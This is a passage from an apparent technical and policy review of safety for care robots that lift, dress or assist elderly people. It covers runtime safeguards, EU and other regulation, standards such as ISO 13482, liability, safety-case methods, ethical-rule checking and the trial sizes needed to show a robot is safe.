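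In *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems*, Kungurtsev, Di Frenna and colleagues (2026) argue that learning can reduce rare dangers but can't provide comprehensive guarantees. They want these guarantees to come from physical models and explicit rules, and demonstrate the approach on a simulated robot that brings medicines and meals. Their argument is strong for the robot's movements, since engineers can measure how quickly an arm brakes, but weaker for people's behavior, because physical models can't predict whether a resident will refuse to put on her cardigan.

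Other monitors try to detect when a policy or forecast is failing, rather than block individual actions. Hossain and colleagues' forecaster produces a score that rises when its input is unlike the training data. On a standard collection of recorded movements, the 10% of cases with the highest scores had 1.79 times the average error. That makes the score a useful warning, but these cases contained only 18% of the total error, so an alarm set at this level would miss most of it.

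Lowering the alarm threshold catches more failures but also causes more false alarms. Suppose a detector checks the robot ten times a second during a one-minute transfer and wrongly raises the alarm in 0.1% of checks. If the checks were independent, 45% of transfers would include at least one false alarm. A needless stop wastes time when the robot is folding towels but can be dangerous when it is carrying someone, so a detector that is good enough for housework may be unusable for lifting.

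### RoboAssist's three layers

In *RoboAssist*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) combined several of these safeguards on a humanoid that fetches instruments for a surgeon. The robot, again a Unitree G1, uses a language model to plan its work and a vision-language-action model to grasp objects and hand them over.

The first layer applies while the robot walks. Engineers mark a protected region around the surgeon, and the robot's speed depends on its distance *d* from the edge:

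*v* = α(*d*) × *v*_planned if *d* > 0; *v* = 0 if *d* ≤ 0

The factor α falls from about 1 towards 0 as the robot gets closer. During a handover the robot has to reach into the surgeon's space, so a second layer takes over. A model uses camera images to check whether the surgeon is too close or has moved unexpectedly. If so, the robot breaks off the handover and moves away until the model classifies the situation as safe again.

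The third layer stops the robot if it detects abnormal force, a joint moving too fast or persistent shaking. It doesn't use cameras, and it overrides the other two layers. The stop is latched, meaning the robot stays still until someone outside the system releases it.

Jia and colleagues tested the robot in simulated surgery, where it handed over the right object in 93% of 15 single-object trials. To test the safety layers, they recorded how the robot slowed near the protected region, then ran five trials at close range and five with the hazard in the cameras' blind zone. In the blind zone, the robot protected the person in 40% of trials without the third layer and in all of them with it.

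This shows why a robot shouldn't depend on cameras alone, but with five successes out of five, the true miss rate could still be as high as 45%. The paper doesn't report false alarms or test what happens if a person pushes or holds on to the robot.

The force layer responded in 20 milliseconds and the image model in 4.8 seconds, although the two measurements started from different triggers. If the robot in the distance example needed 4.8 seconds to react, it would have to stay more than 12 metres away. The image model is therefore too slow to prevent a sudden collision, though it can be used to check whether it is a good moment to begin a handover. The force layer is fast enough to limit a collision, but it responds only after the robot has touched something.

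The setting is also easier than elderly care, because a surgeon is alert, expects the robot and can step back from it once it has stopped.

### When the robot is holding someone

When a robot is carrying a woman from her bed to a wheelchair, she can't step back from it. Most of these safeguards make the robot stop, move away or give way, and none of those responses is safe for her while it is holding her up.

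| Safeguard | Problem in the middle of a transfer |
|---|---|
| Keeping a distance | The robot is already touching her, so the rule protects only bystanders |
| Worst-case reachability | If she might make any movement at all, every action could end in a fall |
| Confidence-aware forecast | When she twists, the forecast widens until no plan looks safe |
| Conformal margin | A margin from calm transfers is too narrow for a spasm |
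| Low force limit | The arms give way under her weight |
| Learned filter or failure detector | A correct alarm doesn't provide a safe action |
| Latched stop | She hangs there until someone releases the robot |

GentleHumanoid's force limits are too low for lifting a person. Even if all six points it controls pushed straight up with 15 N each, they would provide 90 N, less than a fifth of the force needed to hold up a 50 kg person. The robot demonstrated help with standing up, but at these limits it can only steady someone whose legs carry most of the weight. A robot that lifts people needs a high force limit in the direction that supports them and low limits in the directions that squeeze them. Contact also changes quickly when someone slips in the robot's arms, and *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025), a survey, points out that reachability safeguards that rely on calculations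 made in advance adapt poorly to such changes.

It would help to know before each phase whether the robot could still end it safely. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, study this question for legged robots, which can fall if someone cuts the power. They define the value of a situation as

V_stop(*x*) = P(the robot reaches a stable final pose in time, without a fall or forbidden collision)

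assuming that it begins its emergency routine in situation *x*. They simulated stops from many moments of a task and trained a neural network to estimate this probability. Most moments were easy, so they concentrated the simulations on borderline ones. This reduced the most dangerous error, in which the monitor wrongly judges that the robot can stop safely. When the estimate falls below a chosen level, the monitor starts the stop while it can still succeed.

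The final pose in their system is standing with both feet on the ground and both arms raised. That is sensible for a robot with empty hands, but a robot carrying someone would drop her. To transfer a person from bed to chair, the routine would need two possible endings, lowering her back onto the bed or finishing the move to the chair. Suppose that halfway across, lowering her back would succeed 93% of the time and finishing the move 94%. If something goes wrong there, the robot should carry on to the chair. But if the designers require a 99% success rate, the robot shouldn't lift her at all, because every transfer passes through this halfway point.

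The robot could also check her condition before the lift and wait if she is agitated. This check can't rule out a spasm ten seconds later, and the accuracy of an estimate from simulated transfers depends on how realistic the simulated person is.

If she does slip, the robot has very little time to react. A body in free fall drops 2 mm in 20 milliseconds, 20 cm in 0.2 seconds and more than a metre in half a second. RoboAssist's image model would respond more than four seconds after she reached the floor. A force or touch sensor could detect the slip early enough for the robot to tighten its hold or lower its arms with her, provided engineers have prepared that movement in advance and the motors are strong enough.

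## Safety standards and law for care robots

A maker may have to prove to someone else that such safeguards work, depending largely on what it sells the robot for. A hypothetical wheeled robot with two arms fetches glasses and newspapers, and offers a padded forearm to someone getting up from an armchair. It learned both skills from data, and its maker plans to release a new version of its control policy every month.

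### A fetching robot or a standing aid

Two care robots with the same hardware and control policy can fall under different EU rules depending on how they are marketed. The EU's ordinary product rules apply to a robot marketed for fetching things around the house, but one marketed for helping people whose legs are too weak to stand up alone is probably a medical device, because the EU's definition includes products intended to compensate for a disability.

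American law also classifies care robots by intended use. A maker can sell a robot that fetches objects without prior approval, but must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about a substantial hazard within 24 hours of learning of it. The FDA regulates patient lifts as medical devices and would probably treat the standing aid as one too. In Japan, the company Cyberdyne has sold versions of its HAL exoskeleton both as a medical device for therapy and as a non-medical aid for everyday support.

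| | Sold for fetching things at home | Sold for helping people with weak legs to stand |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Machine, or possibly a household appliance | Probably a medical device that must also meet some machinery rules |
| United States | Consumer product | Probably a medical device |
| Japan | Consumer product | Care equipment, or a medical device if the maker claims to treat a condition |
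| China | Consumer product | Assistive product or medical device, depending on the claim |

A maker can't always get the lighter rules by choosing its words carefully. Regulators also look at advertisements, and a video of a frail woman pulling herself up on the robot would undermine a claim that it only fetches. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, also requires makers to plan for misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour". Older people will predictably grab a sturdy robot to steady themselves, even if the manual warns against it.

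Classifying a product as a medical device doesn't always bring stricter checks. Ordinary patient hoists are usually in the EU's lowest class of medical device, for which the maker declares conformity without an outside assessment. A simple standing aid might be in that class too.

The fetching robot may face even lighter regulation. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if the EU's rules on electrical or radio equipment cover them. A robot vacuum cleaner fits that description fairly well. A humanoid that makes beds is a less clear case, but if it fits, the regulation's requirements for learned safety functions would not apply to it.

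The rules also depend on where a robot is used. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues note that technology in a care home has to fit accreditation, audits and clinical governance, while consumer protection and general safety law mainly govern its use in private homes. The same robot may therefore get less scrutiny in a private home, where there may be nobody around to help.

### ISO 13482 and its revision

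Laws set general goals, and technical standards give the details. The main standard for care robots is ISO 13482, published in 2014, which covers robots that run errands, physically assist people or carry them. Japan and China have adopted it as a national standard. Following it is usually voluntary, but if the European Commission has formally listed a standard, authorities presume that a product following that standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

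The maker starts with a hazard analysis. The robot might tip over when a heavy man leans on one of its arms, pinch a finger in its elbow joint or drive off while someone is holding on. The maker first tries to remove each hazard by design, for instance with a heavier base. It then adds protective functions, such as one that locks the wheels while the arm bears weight. Finally, it warns users about the remaining risks, though warnings help little if the user has dementia.

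Each protective function must also be reliable enough for the hazard it controls. Engineers often express this reliability as a performance level from a to e, which limits how often the function may fail dangerously, leaving it unable to work if someone needs it.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour, fewer than | Upper limit for 10,000 robots running all year |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 10,000 | 8,760 |
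| b | 1 in 100,000 | 876 |
| c | 3 in 1,000,000 | 263 |
| d | 1 in 1,000,000 | 88 |
| e | 1 in 10,000,000 | 9 |

Most of these failures would hurt nobody, because people rarely need the safety function at the moment it is broken. The camera-based safeguard that Thumm and colleagues tested just meets level d, but it would reach only level a if a person were within the robot's reach the whole time, as when the robot helps someone dress.

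Engineers traditionally calculate these levels from how often parts break and how well the design detects faults. Component failure rates don't include errors that occur when nothing has broken, such as a camera model mistaking a woman in a grey cardigan for an armchair. The maker has to use tests with people like her to estimate how often such errors occur.

Machines with fixed behaviour suit the standard better. In 2014, Panasonic's Resyone bed became one of the first to be certified. Part of the bed detaches to become a wheelchair, so nobody has to lift the person.

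In June 2026, ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, listed the final draft of its revised ISO 13482 as awaiting approval. The 2014 edition remains in force until the new one is published. The draft changes the title from "personal care robots" to "service robots" and excludes medical uses. A maker that calls its standing aid a medical device therefore needs another standard, such as ISO 14971 on medical risk management. CEN (2026), the European standards body, lists draft guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning.

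An earlier draft of the revision, CEN's *prEN ISO 13482* (2024), also sets no requirements for using service robots to transport people. If the final text keeps that exclusion, it will have no rules for a robot like AIREC carrying someone from bed to wheelchair.

### Robots that have to balance

Existing industrial standards don't address the hazards of mobile robots that must actively keep their balance, such as those with legs, according to the proposal for a new standard published by the British standards body BSI. ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. According to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would mean publication around mid-2028.

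In June 2026, ISO listed the text as a committee draft, an early stage when large changes are still possible. It applies only to industrial environments, so it will not cover homes or, presumably, nursing homes. A manufacturers' association could cite it as good practice, but a household humanoid like NEO would still fall under ISO 13482, which wasn't written specifically for two-legged machines.

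In the meantime, the EU's Machinery Regulation sets a general requirement that machines be stable enough not to overturn or fall during use. A robot that topples when someone cuts its power seems unlikely to meet this requirement unless it can reliably sit or kneel before losing power.

ISO is also drafting ISO 25874, a standard with safety requirements common to industrial and service robots. The working draft of April 2026 states that people of any age or ability may use service robots. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards are not being adapted as fast as the technology develops.

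Two other standards are relevant but narrower. A robot could meet both and still respond badly when a confused resident grabs its wrist. IEC 63310, published in 2025, sets performance criteria for assisted-living robots in connected homes, so it mainly concerns how well a robot does its job. UL 3300, a North American safety standard for consumer, service and educational robots, covers hazards such as fire, electric shock and moving parts.

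### Force limits from healthy adults

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work beside factory staff, sets the best-known limits on how hard a robot may press on a person. When a robot traps part of someone's body, the limit is 140 newtons (N) for the hand or chest and 65 N for the face. For a brief impact, most limits for body parts other than the head are twice as high.

The specification's pressure limits draw on a study at the University of Mainz, in which 100 healthy adults reported when pressure at 29 points on the body began to hurt. Since pain usually begins well before injury, the limits leave a factory worker some margin of safety. That margin may disappear for an 86-year-old with thin skin, brittle bones or blood-thinning medicine. She may also feel pain late because of nerve damage, or be unable to tell anyone.

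The 140 N chest limit is four times the pull at which the Sheffield dressing robot paused. The specification that sets this limit is now part of the industrial standard ISO 10218-2, according to Humanoid Liability's *ISO 25785 Humanoid Safety Standards*. The companion standard for the robot itself excludes healthcare robots, aids for physically impaired people and consumer products (ISO, 2025). A maker can still use the specification's force limits, but would have to justify them for frail users. A standing aid, like a lifting robot, would also need separate limits for supporting someone and for squeezing them.

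### What European law requires of learned safety functions

The dates below include the changes made by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| From | Rules |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act rules for listed high-risk uses, such as emotion recognition (originally August 2026) |
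| 2 August 2028 | AI Act rules for high-risk AI in medical devices and some other products (originally August 2027) |
| 2 August 2028 at the latest | Equivalent AI requirements for machines, which the Commission still has to write |

As of early December 2026, the old Machinery Directive therefore still applies, and none of the AI Act's detailed requirements for high-risk systems do.

When the Machinery Regulation takes effect in January 2027, makers of most machines can still check their own designs and declare them compliant. But Annex I requires an independent testing organisation, called a notified body, to assess systems "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". This seems to cover a learned camera model that stops a robot when someone steps in front of it.

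It is disputed whether "self-evolving" includes a model that stops learning before sale. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that it can, because the term depends on the system's ability to adapt its behaviour, not on when it learned to do so. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports industry associations' complaint that the meaning was unsettled. If the term covered only models that keep learning after sale, most of today's robots would not need the outside assessment. The Commission planned to publish an official guide in the last quarter of 2026, according to IBF Solutions, but had released only draft chapters by October.

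The rule also seems not to cover the learned policy by which the robot offers its forearm, because the Machinery Regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure, and the policy's purpose is to help someone up. If the maker adds hand-written limits on speed and force, those limits are the safety functions, and no notified body has to examine the learned policy.

This gives makers a good reason to use simple safeguards that engineers can check, such as limits on speed and force. But the robot can stay within those limits and still withdraw its arm just as the woman puts her weight on it.

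The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, probably doesn't close this gap. As amended by the Digital Omnibus, it defines a safety component to include any component whose failure endangers people, and the policy meets that definition. But under Article 6(1), AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the product also needs a third-party assessment, so whether the policy is high-risk again depends on the machinery rules. Draft guidelines from May 2026 should make the classification easier, but Ahmadi and Haas (2026) point out that the guidelines create no new obligations.

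Other requirements apply to the robot whoever assesses it. If the Machinery Regulation treats its behaviour as self-evolving:

- The control system must not let it act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- People must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe.
- Software-based safety systems must record data about their decisions, and the maker must keep the data for a year.

The regulation also addresses the danger of stopping at the wrong moment. An emergency stop must not create additional risks, and a machine doesn't need one if the stop wouldn't lessen the danger. Losing the network connection must not create a hazard or make any machine drop what it is holding.

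KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes a late and contentious change that moved the AI requirements for machines from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the change is meant to reorganise the obligations rather than drop them, but that much depends on what the Commission writes.

Two of these obligations could make a difference in care. The AI Act requires training and test data to represent the people a system will be used on, so it would be hard to show that a dressing robot tested only on people under 40 complies. It also requires makers to report serious incidents, which could begin to supply the missing injury counts, though not the hours of use.

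From December 2027, a robot that detects distress from a resident's face may fall under the separate rules for emotion recognition. Detecting pain or tiredness doesn't count as emotion recognition, so the maker may prefer to build a pain detector even if detecting fear would be more useful.

### When the certified robot changes every month

All these assessments examine one version of a product. A hoist that passes in March is essentially the same in September, apart from wear. The hypothetical robot will have had six new control policies by then, and each may respond differently when someone puts a hand on its wrist.

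Testing every version thoroughly would be very expensive. To show with 95% confidence that a version makes someone fall in fewer than 1 in 1,000 assisted stands, the maker needs about 3,000 trials without a fall. If it releases a new version every month, it has to run about 100 trials a day, preferably with people as frail as the customers.

The Machinery Regulation covers updates partly through its rules on substantial modifications. A substantial modification is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that requires certain new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties, so a care home that retrains the robot on its own recordings could become legally responsible for the whole machine.

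The maker's own monthly updates are planned, so they seem to fall outside this definition. The maker must still keep the product compliant and, in the original risk assessment, consider how it might evolve. If a notified body has approved the design, the maker must also report changes that could affect compliance. But if a policy needed no outside assessment, the maker alone judges whether the new version is safe. CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* (2026) reports that official guidance on substantial modification was still in progress in April.

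Medical regulators have gone further in approving changes in advance. In the United States, a maker can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how the maker will test them and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release the updates it covers without a new application. Japan has had a similar procedure since 2020, and under the AI Act, changes that the maker specified in advance do not need a fresh assessment.

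This works best when a fixed test can measure most of what matters. A program that finds tumours in scans can be tested on the same 5,000 images after every update. A robot that helps people stand can't be tested on a fixed set of frightened, dizzy or confused people, and a recording can't show how someone would have reacted to the new version's movements.

Small losses can also add up. Suppose a regulator accepts any update that lowers a robot's success rate by no more than 0.2 percentage points from the previous version. After two years of monthly updates, the success rate could be 4.8 points lower without any update breaking the rule. Guidelines from China's medical device regulator avoid this for AI software retrained on new data by comparing its performance with that of the last registered version, not the last update.

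It might be more practical to let a robot update its fetching skill freely but freeze its skill at helping people stand until the maker has retested it. That requires a separate control policy for each skill. If one model controls both, training it to fetch better could change how the robot supports a person's weight without anyone noticing.

The new EU rules will make it easier to trace which software a robot was running. Makers must keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload, but the log might not include a robot's control policy if that policy doesn't count as safety software.

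### Who answers when three parties share control

Suppose a care robot hesitates while helping a resident stand up and calls a remote operator, who raises the robot's arm. The connection drops, the robot pulls back, and the resident breaks her hip. The care home had switched on the standing function for her even though she has dementia and the manual excluded people with dementia.

The manufacturer would be the most obvious target for a claim. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they weren't careless. It treats software as a product and covers defects caused by updates the manufacturer controls. A robot that pulls away when its connection fails would probably count as defective, since the Machinery Regulation prohibits hazards from lost connections.

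The operator's employer would be liable mainly under national negligence law for the operator's bad steering, as would the care home for using the robot with the wrong person. Their mistakes don't reduce what the maker owes the resident under the directive. She can claim the full amount from the maker without having to work out how much each party contributed to the accident. The maker can then try to recover part of that amount from the others.

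She still has to show that the robot was defective. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. She has three years to bring a claim, but the Machinery Regulation requires data on safety decisions to be kept for only one year, and solely to show authorities that the machine complies. If her family waits 18 months, the best record of the accident may have been deleted.

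The supplier of the underlying model could be a fourth party. If the supplier rules out healthcare use, as Google DeepMind does for its robotics models, a maker that uses the model in a standing aid anyway will find it hard to blame the supplier. Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to consider the current state of science and technology in their risk assessments, not just existing standards, to avoid liability.

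Japan and China also hold manufacturers liable for defective products without requiring proof of carelessness, and American rules vary by state. In all these places, liability law mostly compensates people after they have been harmed. It may make companies more careful, but a small company that goes bankrupt after a serious accident can't pay the victims unless it has insurance.

### Whether strict rules delay help

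Four European industry associations asked for at least two more years before the machinery rules on learned safety functions applied. Their *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025) argued that companies might interpret the requirements differently. The associations represent makers of construction, garden, machine-tool and material-handling equipment, but care robots face the same uncertainty. According to IBF Solutions, the associations' later paper on cybersecurity rules alone put the cost at more than €1 million for each basic machine design.

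A similar cost would burden small makers most. €1 million adds €100 to the price of each robot when spread over 10,000 robots, but €5,000 when spread over the 200 that a household trial in China's national pilot requires. If the higher price keeps a useful standing aid off the market, some people who live alone will keep struggling out of their chairs without help, and some of them will fall.

The European Trade Union Confederation replied that learned safety functions are rightly classed as high-risk, and that delaying the outside assessment would lead to more machines that don't comply. It added that companies that hadn't prepared since the rules were announced wouldn't prepare if given more time. The associations dropped the AI part of their request in 2026 without giving a reason.

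The objection is strongest where makers have to wait for authorities. The Digital Omnibus attributes the postponements to late standards and late national preparations, which even a careful company can't speed up. But the outside assessment seems to apply only to learned safety functions, so a maker can avoid it by using conventional ones. Speeding up the standards and guidance would be more useful than dropping the assessment, because buyers can't judge for themselves whether a learned person detector works.

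Trials can also begin before a robot is ready for general sale, because the Digital Omnibus provides for real-world testing of AI in machines under a new Article 60a. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act's research exemption doesn't cover such testing. A supervised trial of the standing aid in a few nursing homes could help some residents now and provide evidence for a wider release, as long as the maker records falls as well as successful stands.

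## Safety cases and the evidence they would need

Before a care robot enters a supervised trial or general release, someone has to decide whether the evidence for its safety is good enough. A safety case sets out the reasoning behind that decision so that others can check it. It makes a claim, such as "this robot never pulls on a sleeve with more than 15 newtons (N)". The evidence might be 500 pulls on a test rig, none of them above that force. The argument explains why the rig results support the claim. For example, a circuit separate from the learned policy might cap the motor current, so that the force stays within the limit whatever the policy does.

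Writing the argument down makes its weak points easier to find. The force at the gripper depends on the arm's posture as well as on the motor current, so a reviewer would ask whether the rig tests covered the arm both bent and stretched out. A reviewer who had only the test reports might not think to ask that.

A claim about the whole robot is too broad for any single test, so engineers split it into smaller claims until a test or calculation can support each one. They often draw the result as a tree.

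### York's guides for whole robots and learned parts

Two guides from the University of York help makers build such a tree. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers a whole autonomous system in its surroundings. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) covers a single learned component, such as the model that finds a resident's arm in a camera image.

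SACE starts from the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its working life. It requires one argument covering use within the stated operating conditions and another covering use outside them, because a robot may leave those conditions without anyone planning it.

The first of the guide's eight stages is to define the operating conditions in enough detail to identify dangers. In one example, the description of an office mentions "doors" but not their material, which matters because a robot's laser scanner may miss a translucent door. For a dressing robot, "arm" would be just as vague, because a stiff arm and a trembling one present different dangers. The second stage is to look for dangerous combinations of a situation and a decision by the robot. For example, the robot might decide to keep pulling a sleeve when it has reached the resident's elbow and the resident grabs the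 gripper.

In the remaining stages, the maker specifies how the robot must behave in these scenarios and turns this behavior into requirements for each part of the design. The maker also looks for failures the design introduces, plans for use outside the operating conditions, and tests the result.

AMLAS applies when a learned component has to meet one of those requirements. Its six stages cover scope, requirements, data, training, testing and installation. The hardest step is probably turning a requirement about the world into one that engineers can test on a model. In an example from driving, the car has to identify pedestrians near a crossing. The model must therefore draw a box around each pedestrian that is at most 10% larger than necessary.

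For a dressing robot, "don't drag the sleeve against the arm" might become "locate the elbow to within 3 cm in 99.9% of images, including those of trembling arms". The maker would then need many images of frail, trembling arms, which the published dressing studies don't provide.

A safety case requires considerable paperwork even for one component. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for the pedestrian detector in an emergency brake, explains that the AMLAS method produces 34 pieces of safety evidence.

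Neither guide defines how safe a system must be. SACE assumes that an acceptable definition already exists, and AMLAS takes the acceptable risk as an input. SACE also covers only the work before a robot enters use, so monitoring it afterwards needs a separate plan.

### Extending the methods to newer kinds of AI

AMLAS mainly concerns models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning, using a simulated delivery vehicle as its example. One difficulty is that the reward influences which situations the policy explores, and so which data it learns from. A reviewer of a lifting robot like AIREC therefore couldn't approve the training data without also examining the reward.

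The University of York's *The BIG Argument* describes a broader kind of safety case for general-purpose models, which is balanced, integrated and grounded ("BIG"). Such a case weighs safety alongside issues like privacy and fairness, connects the technical argument to the social and ethical ones, and follows established safety practice. This would suit a care robot that uses a language model, because many of the harms it could cause involve deception or privacy rather than force. The maker would still have to find the evidence, since the framework only organises the argument.

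*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes three ways to argue that an advanced AI system is safe. The system may be unable to cause the harm, something else may prevent the harm, or people may have good reason to trust the system. For a dressing robot, these arguments would be that its motors are too weak to break a bone, that a limiter stops a hard pull, and that its policy is reliably gentle. Engineers can test the motors and the limiter on a rig, but it is much harder to show that the policy is gentle with everyone, so a good safety case would rely on the policy as little as possible.

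### A safety case for putting on cardigans

Suppose a nursing home wants to try a robot that puts cardigans on residents under narrow operating conditions. The resident sits in a chair, can hold out an arm, understands "stop" and has agreed that morning. The cardigans have wide sleeves. The home excludes people with stiff shoulders, very fragile skin or blood-thinning medicine. A trained carer stays within reach, and the software doesn't change during the trial.

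The main claim is that, in these conditions, the robot injures residents no more often than a carer would. It depends on six smaller claims:

| Hazard | Claim, including the safeguard | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The resident is confused or unwell that day | The carer notices and doesn't start the robot | Comparison of carers' decisions with a nurse's independent assessments |
| The policy pulls too hard | A separate limiter keeps the pull below 15 N | Rig tests in every posture, including tests with faults |
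| A permitted pull still causes injury | Pulls below 15 N don't harm these residents | Measurements on people of similar frailty, with skin and joint checks the next day |
| A finger catches inside the sleeve | The robot pauses when the force rises, and the carer frees the hand | Staged snags with a dummy hand that contains sensors |
| The resident pulls away or grabs the gripper | The gripper lets go of the cardigan | Staged grabs from many directions, both weak and strong |
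| The robot stops with the sleeve half on | The carer can free the arm within a minute | Timed drills, including power cuts |

The weakest claim is that pulls below 15 N are harmless. The maker can test on a rig that the limiter works, but that test doesn't measure what 15 N does to a thumb bent back inside the sleeve. The Sheffield threshold of 15 N came from tests on healthy volunteers. It would be unethical to find the threshold for frail people by pulling harder until they get hurt, so the maker would have to start well below 15 N, raise the limit slowly and check for bruises each time.

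Three of the six claims also depend on the carer. If the home later wanted to leave the robot alone with residents to save staff time, these claims would need new safeguards. The hardest case would be a resident who is calm when the robot starts but frightened by the time the sleeve reaches her elbow, because the robot itself would have to detect that it was now outside its operating conditions.

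### Writing down when to call for help

A safety case may also have to show that a robot respects people's wishes. Engineers can write such requirements as SLEEC rules, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they express. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a SLEEC rule as a default response followed by exceptions, each of which replaces the response before it.

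Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, give an example from ALMI, a prototype home robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. The robot helps its user cook pasta and calls for help in an emergency. In plain English, two of its rules were:

- When the smoke alarm goes off, call emergency support within two minutes.
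- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless they don't agree, in which case don't call for four minutes.

Rules that each seem sensible on their own can conflict. Suppose a woman falls at 10:00 and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off at 10:01. The smoke rule requires a call by 10:03, but the fall rule forbids one until 10:04, so the robot has to break one of them.

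A checker finds such conflicts by translating the rules into formal logic and searching for sequences of events that leave the robot with no permitted response. Calinescu and colleagues describe one tool that compares rules in pairs and another, LEGOS-SLEEC, that checks the whole set together. The researchers resolve this conflict by shortening the ban to one minute, which lets the robot call between 10:01 and 10:03. Letting a smoke alarm override a refusal immediately would arguably be better, since a fire also endangers the neighbours.

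LEGOS-SLEEC found a worse problem. An unconscious person can't agree to anything, so the original rule forbids a call for the person who most needs one. The revised rule applies the ban only to people who respond:

| Does she respond? | Does she agree to a call? | What the robot must do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Call within four minutes |
| Yes | No | Not call for one minute |
| No | No | Call within four minutes |

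The second row still leaves a gap. After the minute is up, the robot may call but doesn't have to, so a woman who refuses help because she is confused could lie there all night. An unclear answer also counts as a refusal under this rule. A further rule could require the robot to ask again after five minutes and alert a carer. LEGOS-SLEEC can find gaps like this only if someone has listed the bad outcome as one to avoid.

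The order of the exceptions also matters. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) discusses a rule that a robot should open the curtains on request, unless the user is undressed, unless the user is highly distressed. The last exception overrides the one before it, so the robot opens the curtains for someone who is both undressed and highly distressed. Earlier work translated "unless" as a logical "or", which led to inconsistencies when a rule had several exceptions.

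People can also change their minds during a task. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), the same checker found a conflict in a system that monitors a patient's vital signs outdoors. If the patient restricts tracking during a walk, the new consent forbids monitoring that another rule requires, and the controller gets stuck. A dressing robot would face a similar conflict if a resident refused a cardigan with one arm already in it. If the robot simply stopped, the sleeve would still attach her to it, so the rule for refusals has to include a way to take the sleeve off.

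### Correct rules and a missed fall

Software can also check whether a robot's design obeys the rules, so engineers can fix mistakes before anyone builds the robot. In one ALMI design, the robot finished its current task before it dealt with an emergency. The checker produced a sequence in which the robot was fetching ingredients when the person fell, and called for help more than four minutes later.

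But the check covers only what the robot detects. Suppose its fall detector catches 80% of falls, and its software recognises 90% of unresponsive people as unresponsive. If the two kinds of error are independent, the revised rule produces the right call for 0.80 × 0.90 = 72% of people who fall and lose consciousness. In most of the other cases, the robot never registers a fall, so the check finds no violation.

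Mishearing can have the same effect. If a woman says "No, I can't get up" and the robot hears only the "no", it will treat this as a refusal. The safety case therefore needs separate evidence about the fall detector, the speech recogniser and the test for responsiveness. When the robot is unsure, it seems safer for it to call a carer, provided it doesn't call so often that carers stop coming.

### How many dressings would be enough

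The main claim of the cardigan case compares the robot with human carers, so it needs a rate of injury in human care. Such figures are rarely in a convenient form. Nursing-home residents fall 1.7 times a year, according to the average in *Robots in Nursing Homes*, but this includes falls at any time of day. Suppose that one in 50 of these falls happens while a carer is helping the resident dress, and that carers help each resident dress twice a day. The human rate is then

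*p* = (1.7 / 50) / 730 ≈ 1 fall in 21,500 dressings

The share of one in 50 is an assumption, and the answer depends directly on it. By the rule of three, the robot would need about 3/*p* ≈ 64,000 dressings without a fall to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse. A home where the robot dresses 40 residents twice a day would take 2.2 years to reach that number. The calculation treats the dressings as independent, although they all involve the same 40 people.

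| Change to the example | Dressings needed | Time in one home |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64,000 | 2.2 years |
| Human carers record only half of their falls | 32,000 | 1.1 years |
| The robot trial misses half of its falls | 129,000 | 4.4 years |
| One fall happens during the trial | 102,000 | 3.5 years |
| Only falls that break a bone count (1 in 20) | 1.3 million | 44 years |

Reporting gaps can bias the comparison between robots and human carers in either direction. If human carers report only half of the falls that happen in their care, the true human rate is twice the recorded one, and the robot has an easier standard to meet. If the robot's cameras record every stumble while carers write down only injuries, the robot will look worse than it is.

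Severity has the largest effect in the table. The estimate that one fall in 20 breaks a bone is also an assumption, but serious injuries are always rarer than minor ones, so a trial long enough to assess falls will be much too short to assess fractures.

Software updates can make the target of 64,000 dressings unreachable in a single home. With monthly updates, each version gets only about 2,400 dressings there. If the maker counts evidence from the previous version at half its value, from the one before at a quarter, and so on, the total never exceeds 2,400 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 4,800 dressings, however long the trial lasts. The maker would need about 13 homes at once to reach 64,000. How much to discount older evidence is a matter of judgement, but a small bug fix probably calls for a much smaller discount than a new policy.

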